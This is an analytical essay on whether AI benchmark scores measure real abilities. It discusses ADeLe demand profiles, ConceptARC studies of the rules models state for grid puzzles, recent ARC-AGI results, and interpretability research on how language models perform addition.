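The profiles are more convincing when they explain why one model gets very different scores on benchmarks with the same label. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scores almost perfectly on GSM8K. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it solves 61.8% of the easy half and 13.3% of the hard half. Its reasoning could therefore look excellent or very poor, depending on the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues found that GSM8K's problems sit at the low end of the reasoning rubrics, while OlymMATH's easy problems are mostly around level 3 and its hard ones around level 4. All three scores are consistent with a reasoning ability between those two levels.

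The difficulty of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, comes more from knowledge than from reasoning, though companies often cite it in their reports as evidence of reasoning. Its knowledge ratings reach the top levels, while its reasoning ratings centre on 3. The Diamond subset, which has a reputation as the hardest part, demands more knowledge and slightly less reasoning than the full set.

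Zhou and colleagues apply the same argument to *The Illusion of Thinking*. That 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues showed that reasoning models fail on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles get large enough. A tower of three discs takes 7 moves and a tower of ten takes 1,023, but the procedure is the same. On the rubrics, adding discs mostly raises the volume rating, while the reasoning ratings stay at middle levels. Zhou and colleagues therefore conclude that the failures reflect length rather than a lack of reasoning. This holds only if applying a rule without error for a thousand moves is not part of reasoning. The rubrics count that as volume by definition, so the ratings can't settle whether it is.

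### Predicting which questions a model gets right

For each of the fifteen models, the researchers trained a random forest to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly from the question's nineteen ratings. They measured the predictions by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On new questions from tasks the forest had already seen, the AUC averaged 0.838, weighted toward the more accurate models. It was 0.811 when they withheld whole tasks from training and 0.747 when they withheld whole benchmarks. The predictions were well calibrated, with average errors of about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points in the three tests respectively.

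The 2025 preprint compared the ratings with two predictors that work directly from a question's text. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters did equally well on seen tasks (0.840) but worse on new ones (0.788). It took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the random forest that used the ratings took four seconds. A random forest that used word vectors instead reached 0.805 on seen tasks and 0.740 on new ones. According to Zhou and colleagues, both text-based predictors did much worse on new benchmarks. That makes sense, since learning that questions with chemical formulas are hard for a given model doesn't help with a benchmark about law.

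On Microsoft's website, the ADeLe Team describes the result as about 88% accuracy on new tasks. The figure seems to be the AUC of 0.882 for predicting GPT-4o's success, which is not an accuracy and applies to new questions from seen tasks. On unseen tasks, the AUC was 0.851. Always predicting that GPT-4o would succeed would give 71% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5.

The drop on new benchmarks was largest for the reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the collection. Some benchmarks have demand profiles unlike any of the others, and there are too few questions hard enough to make strong models fail. This explanation is plausible, but testing on new benchmarks is also the closest of the three tests to real use, and o1's AUC on that test was only 0.673 when a different language model supplied the ratings.

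### How much do eighteen ratings add to one?

The researchers also repeated the predictions with fewer or simpler ratings, which helps show where the predictive power comes from. In the simplest version, GPT-4o only rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

| Ratings used | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nineteen | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
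| The six most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Bloom's six types of learning goal, plus overall difficulty | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

One number from the same rater achieves most of the improvement over chance that all nineteen ratings achieve. On new benchmarks it reaches 0.699, where chance is 0.5, so its share of the improvement is 0.199 / 0.247, or about 81%. On new questions from seen tasks, the share is 68%. The detailed ratings do add information, and they clearly beat Bloom's classification, which comes from education. But much of what they reflect seems to be the question's general difficulty. The most important rating was calibration, which measures how far a question tests the limits of what one knows, and this is close to measuring difficulty.

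Zhou and colleagues take the predictive power of atypicality, volume and unguessability as evidence that benchmarks measure things they shouldn't. However, atypicality and volume correlate strongly with most of the other demands, so some of that power may come from the abilities themselves. Removing all three lowers the AUC on new questions by only 0.011.

The random forest also never uses the ability profile. It learns directly from the ratings and the model's past answers, so its success can't show that the eighteen ability numbers are right. The Nature paper's supplement includes a prediction that does use them. It subtracts each demand from the matching ability, turns the difference into a probability as in the Rasch model, and averages the probabilities together with a term for guessing. The best version had an AUC of 0.757 across the fifteen models, only slightly better than the single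 difficulty rating. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because nobody fitted this formula to the data.

The formula also shows how far an intuitive reading of the profiles can mislead. The preprint imagines a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, and predicts failure because the second ability falls short by two levels. The four probabilities are

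0.73, 0.12, 0.95, 0.88

If one weak ability were enough to cause failure, the forecast should be near the lowest value, 12%. The averaging method that worked best in the supplement gives 57%, because it lets strong abilities partly offset a weak one.

### Distinct demands and distinct abilities

A model's eighteen ability numbers would look like a profile of distinct strengths and weaknesses even if the model had only one ability. Suppose a model succeeds whenever a question's logic and knowledge ratings add up to 5 or less. Suppose that in a collection of questions, those with high logic ratings always have a knowledge rating of 1, while those with a knowledge rating of 3 have a logic rating of 2 and those with a knowledge rating of 4 have a logic rating of 3. The model then solves logic questions up to level 4 (4 + 1 = 5) but knowledge questions only up to level 3 (3 + 2 = 5, while 4 +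 3 = 7). Its profile shows more logic than knowledge only because of which demands occur together in the questions.

The real collection has plenty of such overlap. Conceptualisation, for example, correlates above 0.8 with two other demands. A question can also count toward several curves if its highest ratings are tied. The published counts for all eighteen curves add up to about 50,600, from only 16,108 questions, so the average question appears on about three curves, and failing it lowers all of them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their filter makes abilities depend on these correlations.

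They defend the rubrics as conceptually distinct, meaning that someone could write a question that rates high on one and low on another. This is a reasonable standard for what questions demand, but two demands can meet it even if every model that handles one also handles the other.

The differences between models are better evidence for distinct abilities. All fifteen models answered essentially the same questions, so overlap among the demands can't easily explain why their curves cross. Small reasoning models beat larger ordinary ones in logic but lose to them in knowledge, whereas the same model should be ahead on every curve if models differed in only one ability. This supports at least two abilities, roughly reasoning and knowledge, which is fewer than eighteen but more than the rankings in Desai and colleagues' study revealed.

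The table of predictions suggests something similar, because six ratings predict results on new benchmarks almost as well as nineteen. Zhou and colleagues reply that a different six might matter elsewhere. Logical reasoning was the second most important rating for predicting the Llama models but was not in the top ten for DeepSeek's, so dropping it would have been a mistake for some models. They also note that current benchmarks contain few questions on spatial reasoning or mind modelling, so they barely test whether those ratings are useful.

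The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of categories is "not that relevant" as long as researchers test how well the categories predict each model's results. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that these eighteen categories are foundational. If several lists would predict about equally well, prediction can show that a list is useful but not that it names the abilities models have.

### Dependence on the rater

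GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the fifteen models tested, and the ratings predicted its results best. This might have happened because GPT-4o gives high ratings to questions it tends to get wrong. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions instead, GPT-4o was still the most predictable model, with an AUC of 0.876, and the average AUC on new questions was 0.835, compared with 0.838 using GPT-4o's ratings. The differences between GPT-4o's ratings and people's were also mostly unrelated to whether GPT-4o got the question wrong.

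A much smaller rater, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed less well with people, and the average AUC fell to 0.803 on new questions and 0.714 on new benchmarks. Shuffling the answer options barely changed GPT-4o's ratings. So the results don't depend on one particular rater, as long as the rater is good enough.

These checks don't rule out a bias that all the raters share. A rater who finds a question hard may give it higher ratings on several rubrics, as the schoolchildren in Campbell and Fiske's example may have done when rating their classmates. This halo effect would raise the correlations between demands, and the ratings could still predict success well. Campbell and Fiske's matrix could test for it, with people and language models as the two methods. GPT-4o's ratings for logic should agree more closely with people's ratings for logic than with people's ratings for conceptualisation. High agreement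 on each rubric separately doesn't show this.

### Newer models and agents

The newest models in the study, o1 and DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, are far behind today's. Since o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, a leading model from 2026 would probably get nearly everything right, and its ability estimates would depend mostly on the extended part of the curve and the assumption about level 20. The method can accommodate harder questions without changing older models' ability estimates much, because those models would mostly fail them, as their curves predict. But someone has to write such questions and describe the levels above 5.

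The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since the 2025 preprint, and it has invited other researchers to help with new versions. The rubrics cover only text, and few of the questions involve interaction. The OECD's 2025 capability indicators don't require new questions because experts assign levels to AI systems directly. The team considers this approach simpler but less robust, because the levels aren't based on models' results on actual questions.

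### What a question demands and what a model does

In one medical question, a 68-year-old woman whose breast cancer has spread to her bones asks for help with back pain, and the solver must choose the right manual treatment from ten options. People and GPT-4o both rated the question 5 for applied science, and GPT-4o answered it correctly. Zhou and colleagues call such cases strange and suggest that either both ratings are wrong or something outside the rubrics affected the result.

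The model may have drawn on extensive knowledge of manual therapy. The question may also have been in its training data, or the model may have ruled out the forceful techniques because they could break weakened bones, which takes much less specialised knowledge. The atypicality rating is meant to capture the risk of memorisation, but it is only the rater's guess at how common a question is, and nobody checked it against the models' training data. The ratings describe what a question appears to require from a person who works it out in the expected way, so a model that takes a shortcut gets the same credit on the applied science curve as one with the knowledge.

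## ConceptARC: right answers and the rules behind them

Shortcuts are easier to spot in grid puzzles because a solver can state the rule it followed in a sentence or two, and a reader can compare that rule with the one the puzzle's designer intended.

### Grids and concepts

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, called demonstrations. Within a puzzle, the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by removing certain shapes. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours.

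Chollet wanted ARC to measure a humanlike form of fluid intelligence, so its puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people are born with or acquire very early. It includes the idea that scenes consist of objects, a sense of small numbers, and simple geometry such as symmetry and containment.

One correct grid is weak evidence that a solver has a concept such as "greater than", because a different strategy may also solve that puzzle. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore wrote ten easy puzzles for each of 16 concepts, each with three test grids, for a total of 480 grids. In the sameness group, one puzzle keeps only objects with the same shape, another keeps lines with the same orientation, and a third compares the two halves of a grid. A solver that gets most of the grids for a concept right probably has the general concept.

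An earlier experiment showed why such variations matter. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) describes a program that came second in an ARC competition. The program had solved one puzzle about the topmost stripe in a grid and another about moving objects to a boundary, but it solved 29% of new puzzles about the first concept and 8% of new puzzles about the second.

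Averaged over ConceptARC's 16 concepts, people solved 91% of the test grids within three guesses in 2023, and GPT-4 solved 19%.

### Performance and competence

Models soon caught up, with a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scoring 88% on a set of 100 ARC puzzles at its high-effort setting. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models with such scores have the ability ARC was built to test.

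The paper's title uses a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is what a test-taker does on a test, and competence, which is the general ability the test is supposed to reveal. Performance can exceed competence when a test has what Messick called irrelevant easiness, and fall short of it when the test has irrelevant difficulty.

In machine learning, shortcut learning means picking up a pattern that gives right answers on the test data but fails elsewhere. In a well-known early example from 2019, Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied language models, tiny by today's standards, that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on the usual test, but they tended to accept any second sentence whose words all appeared in the first. Such a model would conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.

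### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

Beger and colleagues gave ConceptARC's 480 tasks to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, showing the grids either as pictures or as text. In the text version, which most ARC evaluations use, each grid is a table of digits that stand for colors, such as 0 for black and 1 for blue. In some runs, the models could write and execute Python code. They had one attempt per task and had to give both the finished grid and the rule.

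The human data came from Moskvichev and colleagues' study. The participants saw pictures, drew their answers in an editor, and described their rule if the answer was correct.

The team then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on something else. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

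In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom shapes, and Claude's rule matched it. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, smallest first, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule also fitted every demonstration. The invented example below uses three shapes of equal size to show how both rules can fit.

| | Demonstration | Test grid |
|---|---|---|
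| Top shape | Blue (1) | Green (3) |
| Middle shape | Yellow (4) | Blue (1) |
| Bottom shape | Red (2) | Red (2) |
| Left after removing top and bottom | Yellow | Blue |
| Left after removing the two lowest numbers | Yellow | Green |

In the demonstration, the top and bottom shapes happen to have the two lowest numbers, so both rules leave the yellow shape. In the test grid they don't, so the rules give different answers, and Gemini's final grid was wrong. The numbers are arbitrary color labels, so Gemini's rule would have failed on the demonstration too if yellow had been 1 and blue 4.

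Other unintended rules produced correct grids. The answer to one puzzle is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude listed the least frequent numbers in order and chose the second smallest, which happened to be the number in the middle of the row.

A third puzzle asks which shape lies at the bottom of an overlapping stack. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This often works, because the shapes on top hide part of the one below. If a 3 × 3 square lies on a 5 × 5 square, the lower square shows 16 of its 25 cells and has a density of 0.64, while the upper one has a density of 1. But if a plus sign of five cells lies on the large square instead, the square has a density of 20/25 = 0.80 and the plus sign 5/9 = 0.56, so the rule wrongly picks the plus sign. Claude's rule gives the right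 answer on all three of the puzzle's test grids, so nobody could have found this flaw from accuracy alone.

### How often models found the intended rule

With text input, medium reasoning effort and no tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. With pictures, the models got 5.6%, 4.2% and 5.2% right, respectively, while people got 73.0% right on their first guess.

The next table shows which rules lay behind the correct grids. The models' figures are for text input with Python.

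| Correct grids from | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on text can substantially overestimate a model's competence.

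These shares leave out the tasks that a model got wrong, and some of those came with the intended rule as well. For o3 in text without tools, 68.4% of the correct grids and 8.2% of the wrong ones did, so it found the intended rule on

0.771 × 68.4% + 0.229 × 8.2% = 54.6%

of all tasks. The same calculation for the other settings gives the last column below.

| Model and input | Correct grid | Intended rule |
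|---|---|---|
| o3, text, no tools | 77.1% | 54.6% |
| o3, text, Python | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini, text, Python | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude, text, Python | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o3, pictures, no tools | 5.6% | 30.4% |
| o3, pictures, Python | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini, pictures, Python | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude, pictures, Python | 6.9% | 14.4% |

On text inputs, accuracy overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, but not how often Claude did. With Python, Claude found the intended rule as often as o3, although o3's accuracy was 21 points higher. About half of that gap arose because o3 applied the intended rule more reliably, and the rest came from correct grids that o3 produced using unintended or incorrect rules. Claude also lost points for formatting. Its accuracy without tools would have risen from 60.2% to 72.5% if the researchers had accepted grids with flaws such as extra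 brackets or commas.

When tasks are shown as pictures, accuracy understates what all three models understood. Without tools, o3 produced a correct grid for about one task in eighteen but stated the intended rule for nearly a third. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put a shape slightly out of place, and one wrong cell is enough to fail. o3's accuracy was more than 70 points lower with pictures than with text, while the share of tasks for which it stated the intended rule was 24 points lower. Pictures made the rules harder to find, but that explains less than half of the gap in accuracy.

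### Can the stated rules be trusted?

A stated rule is useful evidence only if it is related to the answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid the model produced, and it did in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the input. A match doesn't prove that the model used the rule, since it could have found the grid in some other way and described it afterwards. A match is most informative when the grid is wrong, because the intended rule would not have produced that grid.

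The sorting also required judgement. When four annotators independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on 84.8%, and the agreement score corrected for chance was 0.70. If the true shares were equal, errors of that size would be unlikely to produce a gap between 27% and 7% unless most of them went against the models. That could have happened, because the models' rules mention "cells" and "values" much more often than people's do, and an annotator who recognised the style might have judged them more strictly.

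The human figures are less certain because the team could not classify 18.8% of people's rules. If those rules resembled the others, about 9% of people's correct grids would have come with an unintended or incorrect rule. If none of them were intended rules, the share would have been 26%, about the same as o3's. That is improbable, but the data don't exclude it. Moskvichev and colleagues had also removed 55 of their 482 original participants for empty or nonsensical explanations, so the remaining people were better than average at stating a rule.

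Nobody collected people's rules for the tasks they failed, so it is unclear how often people find the intended rule overall. They found it in at least 54% of attempts (74.0% of 73.0%), or about 67% if the unclassified rules resembled the others. The true figure could be higher, since some people may have found the rule but drawn the grid wrongly. o3 with Python found the intended rule 57% of the time. People's advantage is therefore clearer among correct answers than across all tasks.

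A single attempt is also weak evidence of what a model can do on a particular puzzle. The researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, and only a little over half of them got the same kind of rule each time. Across all its text runs, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the 480 tasks. So o3 could find the intended rule on many puzzles where it had also given an unintended one. It was much more competent if competence means being able to find the concept than if it means relying on the concept every time.

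### People's wrong answers

People also infer rules that the designers did not intend. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 of the original ARC puzzles to 260 people and recorded every change they made to their grids. With up to three attempts per puzzle, the 40 supervised participants solved 89.5% and the 220 online participants solved 80.1%.

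Many of the wrong answers were identical. In one puzzle, the solver has to complete a rotating pattern by adding a red segment. Fifty-four people got it right on their first attempt, but more gave one of three wrong answers. Ahn and colleagues attribute such shared errors to inductive biases, the tendencies that let people generalise from a few examples by ruling out most possible rules in advance.

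The rule a puzzle's designer intended is not always the one people find. On the rotating pattern, a model that stated the intended rule would have disagreed with most of the people who tried the puzzle. This problem is probably smaller in ConceptARC, because its puzzles are simpler.

People and models also seem to find different puzzles hard. Beger and colleagues found no significant correlation between how hard each concept was for people and how hard it was for models. In Ahn and colleagues' data, difficulty correlated at 0.61 with rule complexity and hardly at all with grid size (0.05) or number of colours (−0.05). This is the kind of process evidence Embretson wanted, and it supports the view that the puzzles test rule inference in people. For models, the size of the answer appears to matter more. With text and Python, o3 beat people on ConceptARC's counting puzzles (80% against 61%),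 whose answers are often a single row or column. It did much worse than people on the "clean up" puzzles (47% against 89%), where the solver must remove stray cells and reproduce the rest of the grid.

### Humanlike or abstract?

Beger and colleagues count unintended rules as evidence against humanlike abstraction, which Chollet said ARC could measure, but they don't call those rules incorrect. Even if they are right, such rules may not count against abstract reasoning in general.

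Any set of demonstrations fits many rules, and which one seems natural depends on what the solver sees. Digits, unlike colours, have an order, so a solver who sees digits has some reason to consider it. People might do the same if they saw the text version, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that others have inferred humanlike reasoning from scores on the text version. That is a good answer to those claims, but the comparison between people and models is still confounded by the difference in format.

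Some unintended rules are also quite abstract. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule depended on whether a cell bordered an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues class this as unintended because it uses connections between neighbouring cells as a proxy for containment. But the rule is close to how a mathematician might define "outside", and it works for enclosures of many shapes and sizes, so it seems wrong to group it with sorting shapes by colour number.

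A fairer test of abstraction is whether a rule still works when irrelevant details change, and the published shares allow a rough version of this test. With text and Python, o3's intended rules led to a correct grid 96% of the time and its unintended rules 55% of the time. The figures for Gemini are 95% and 54%. The unintended rules fitted every demonstration but failed on the next grid nearly half the time, which is a failure to generalise even if a model's rules don't need to resemble people's. These averages don't show the large differences among unintended rules.

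In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "@", which leaves the puzzles themselves unchanged. On ARC's public evaluation set, the accuracy of a newer model, GPT-5.2, fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. The researchers conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits, but rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because it would keep the familiar format and disrupt only coincidental patterns in the numbers.

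### Newer models on the ARC series

The three models in the main study date from 2025, and scores on the ARC series have risen sharply since. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as the original but harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's winning entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% the year before.

Another entry shows how researchers could avoid some of the doubts about stated rules. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several agents write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent reviews the results. A program that produces the answer is a rule the system actually used, and researchers could sort such programs into intended and unintended ones, as Beger and colleagues did with stated rules.

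ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) that the score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. The best verified score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup.

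GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had attributed much of GPT-5.6's low score to the loss of its reasoning between moves. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, so it also tests how well the model works with limited memory. Like the picture version of ConceptARC, this setup can understate how well a model works out rules.

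Some process evidence is available for these newer models too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of language models, calls the result impressive, but says in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the key question is how robust the ability is.

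A game tests a player's rule at every move, so a rule that works only by coincidence has many more chances to fail than on a single grid. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore better evidence of abstract reasoning than high scores on the original ARC. They are weak evidence that a model's concepts resemble people's, because a player can predict a game perfectly without dividing it into the objects a person would see. Astra's shorthand would be a good place to look for differences between a model's concepts and people's.

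## Addition: what a model computes and what it says it computed

Beger and colleagues could not check whether models had used the rules they stated for ConceptARC puzzles. Checking this requires looking inside the model, which is easier for a simpler task. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers.

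The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, and it gave 95. When they asked how it got that answer, its explanation gave the method most people learned at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The researchers found that the model's internal computation used a different method.

### Rough size and last digit

To add 36 and 59, Haiku works out two properties of the sum in parallel. One path estimates its size. Internal signals for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to a signal for "a sum near 92". The other path finds its last digit. Signals for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate an entry in a memorised addition table, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

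This works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. The candidates that end in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, and 92 is 3 away from 95 but 7 away from 85. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85 instead. Nothing in the method requires a carry, because the tens digit comes from the estimate. (The real process is less tidy. There is also a path of intermediate precision, and many signals each raise or lower the scores of possible answers.)

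The addition table is there for a mathematical reason. A simple unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. If a single unit had to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, it would have to switch on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

(input from 1 + input from 4) + (input from 2 + input from 3) = (input from 1 + input from 3) + (input from 2 + input from 4)

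If both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the unit would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that detects particular combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9".

### How researchers find and test a path

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one part of the text to another, and layers of neurons, which process it. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most do several unrelated jobs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million "features". Only a few hundred features are active at any point in a text. Many of the features respond to something a person can name.

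For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms to make up for the difference between the substitute and the original model. They then calculate how strongly each active feature influences later ones, drop the weak links, and group similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the main influences between features on that prompt. To label the addition features, they record each one's activity on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99.

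Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by suppressing features in the original. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the last-digit path shut down, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the last digit expected from 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should likewise have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the size features of the two numbers disrupted the size path and left the last-digit path alone. The experiments therefore confirm that the paths are largely separate, but they do not confirm every detail of how the paths work.

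Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer. Some effects on other features follow automatically from how they carry out the intervention, so those effects can't confirm anything.

The model also uses the same features outside arithmetic exercises. The "6 plus 9" feature is active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 is from 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. A benchmark of bare sums thus seems to draw on a mechanism that the model also uses when it isn't asked to add, which gives some support for generalising from the score.

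### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The method takes the attention layers as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to these two numbers. It also doesn't explain how the model detects that a journal reference requires addition.

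The method is also better at showing that a path exists than at showing that no other path does. A carrying mechanism could be hidden in the correction terms, which nobody can interpret. The answers 98 and 91 don't rule this out, since 9 + 9 also produces a carry and would leave the tens digit at 9. But the researchers found two paths that affect the answer and no sign of a carry, so the model's explanation is probably wrong about the carry, though it is right that 6 and 9 matter together.

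### Circles and heuristics

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe addition differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three open models on the same 10,000 sums. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. They found that the models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, which together form a kind of helix.

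On such a circle, adding numbers means adding angles, as on a clock. On the circle of 10, the number 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the circle of 100, the two numbers sit at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle of 10 but only 3.6° apart on the circle of 100. A small error in the angle would therefore leave the last digit identifiable but make the size of the sum approximate, much like the two paths in Haiku.

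To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum given to GPT-J, then replaced the model's internal representation of that number with one for the original number. Inserting the complete original representation raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. The nine-component helix raised it by 7.21, and the nine components that capture the most variance raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than those nine components on three other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers. The researchers also could not isolate the step in which the model combines two helices into the helix of the sum. They suspect the model uses trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

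Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied single neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the combined effect gives 158 the highest score. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the right answers. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a heuristic, counting any overlap above 60% as a match.

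Much of the disagreement over whether models add with an algorithm is about the level of description. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads off one position on the circle of 10. But the accounts don't fit together completely. Some of Haiku's important features respond to sums that begin with certain digits, and circles don't describe these well. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the clock may be only one of several methods in use. They found the helix of the sum less influential in Llama 3.1, the most accurate of their three models.

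*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still regards a unified explanation of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. Most of the evidence also concerns short numbers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), like earlier work, uses only numbers that form a single token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. This separates the mechanism for adding from the mechanism for writing an answer over several tokens, but it leaves open how models produce those longer answers.

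### The model's explanation as evidence

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its internal connections until the answers came out right. Nothing in that process gave it access to its own method. People have similar limits, and Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

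Comparing the explanation with the answer would not have shown that the explanation was wrong, since carrying also gives 95. A stated method is most useful as evidence when it makes a prediction that a rival method doesn't, such as which sums the model should get wrong. Someone who forgets to carry makes mistakes only on sums that require carrying. A model that estimates size poorly could also make mistakes on sums that don't, such as answering 79 for 32 + 57.

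Haiku explained its answer after giving it, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. If a model writes out its working first, each line can influence the next, so after writing "carry the 1" it may then use the 1. This makes the working better evidence than a later explanation, but not proof. Lindsey and colleagues warn that written reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside the model. Their addition example is one false report about one sum, so it can't show how often this happens.

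### Three views of what validity requires

If a model can score 98% on addition by a method nobody teaches, whether the score measures the ability to add depends partly on what validity is. There are three influential views of validity.

In 2004, the psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a causal view of validity, which requires that the attribute exist in the test-taker and that differences in it cause differences in the score. The other two views are Cronbach and Meehl's, in which a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations, and Messick's, which focuses on how scores are interpreted and used. Michael Kane later refined Messick's view.

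For addition, a supporter of the causal view would look for a mechanism that adds. A supporter of the network view would check whether addition scores correlate with subtraction scores and other measures as theory predicts. A supporter of Messick and Kane's view would first ask what someone wants to conclude from the 98%.

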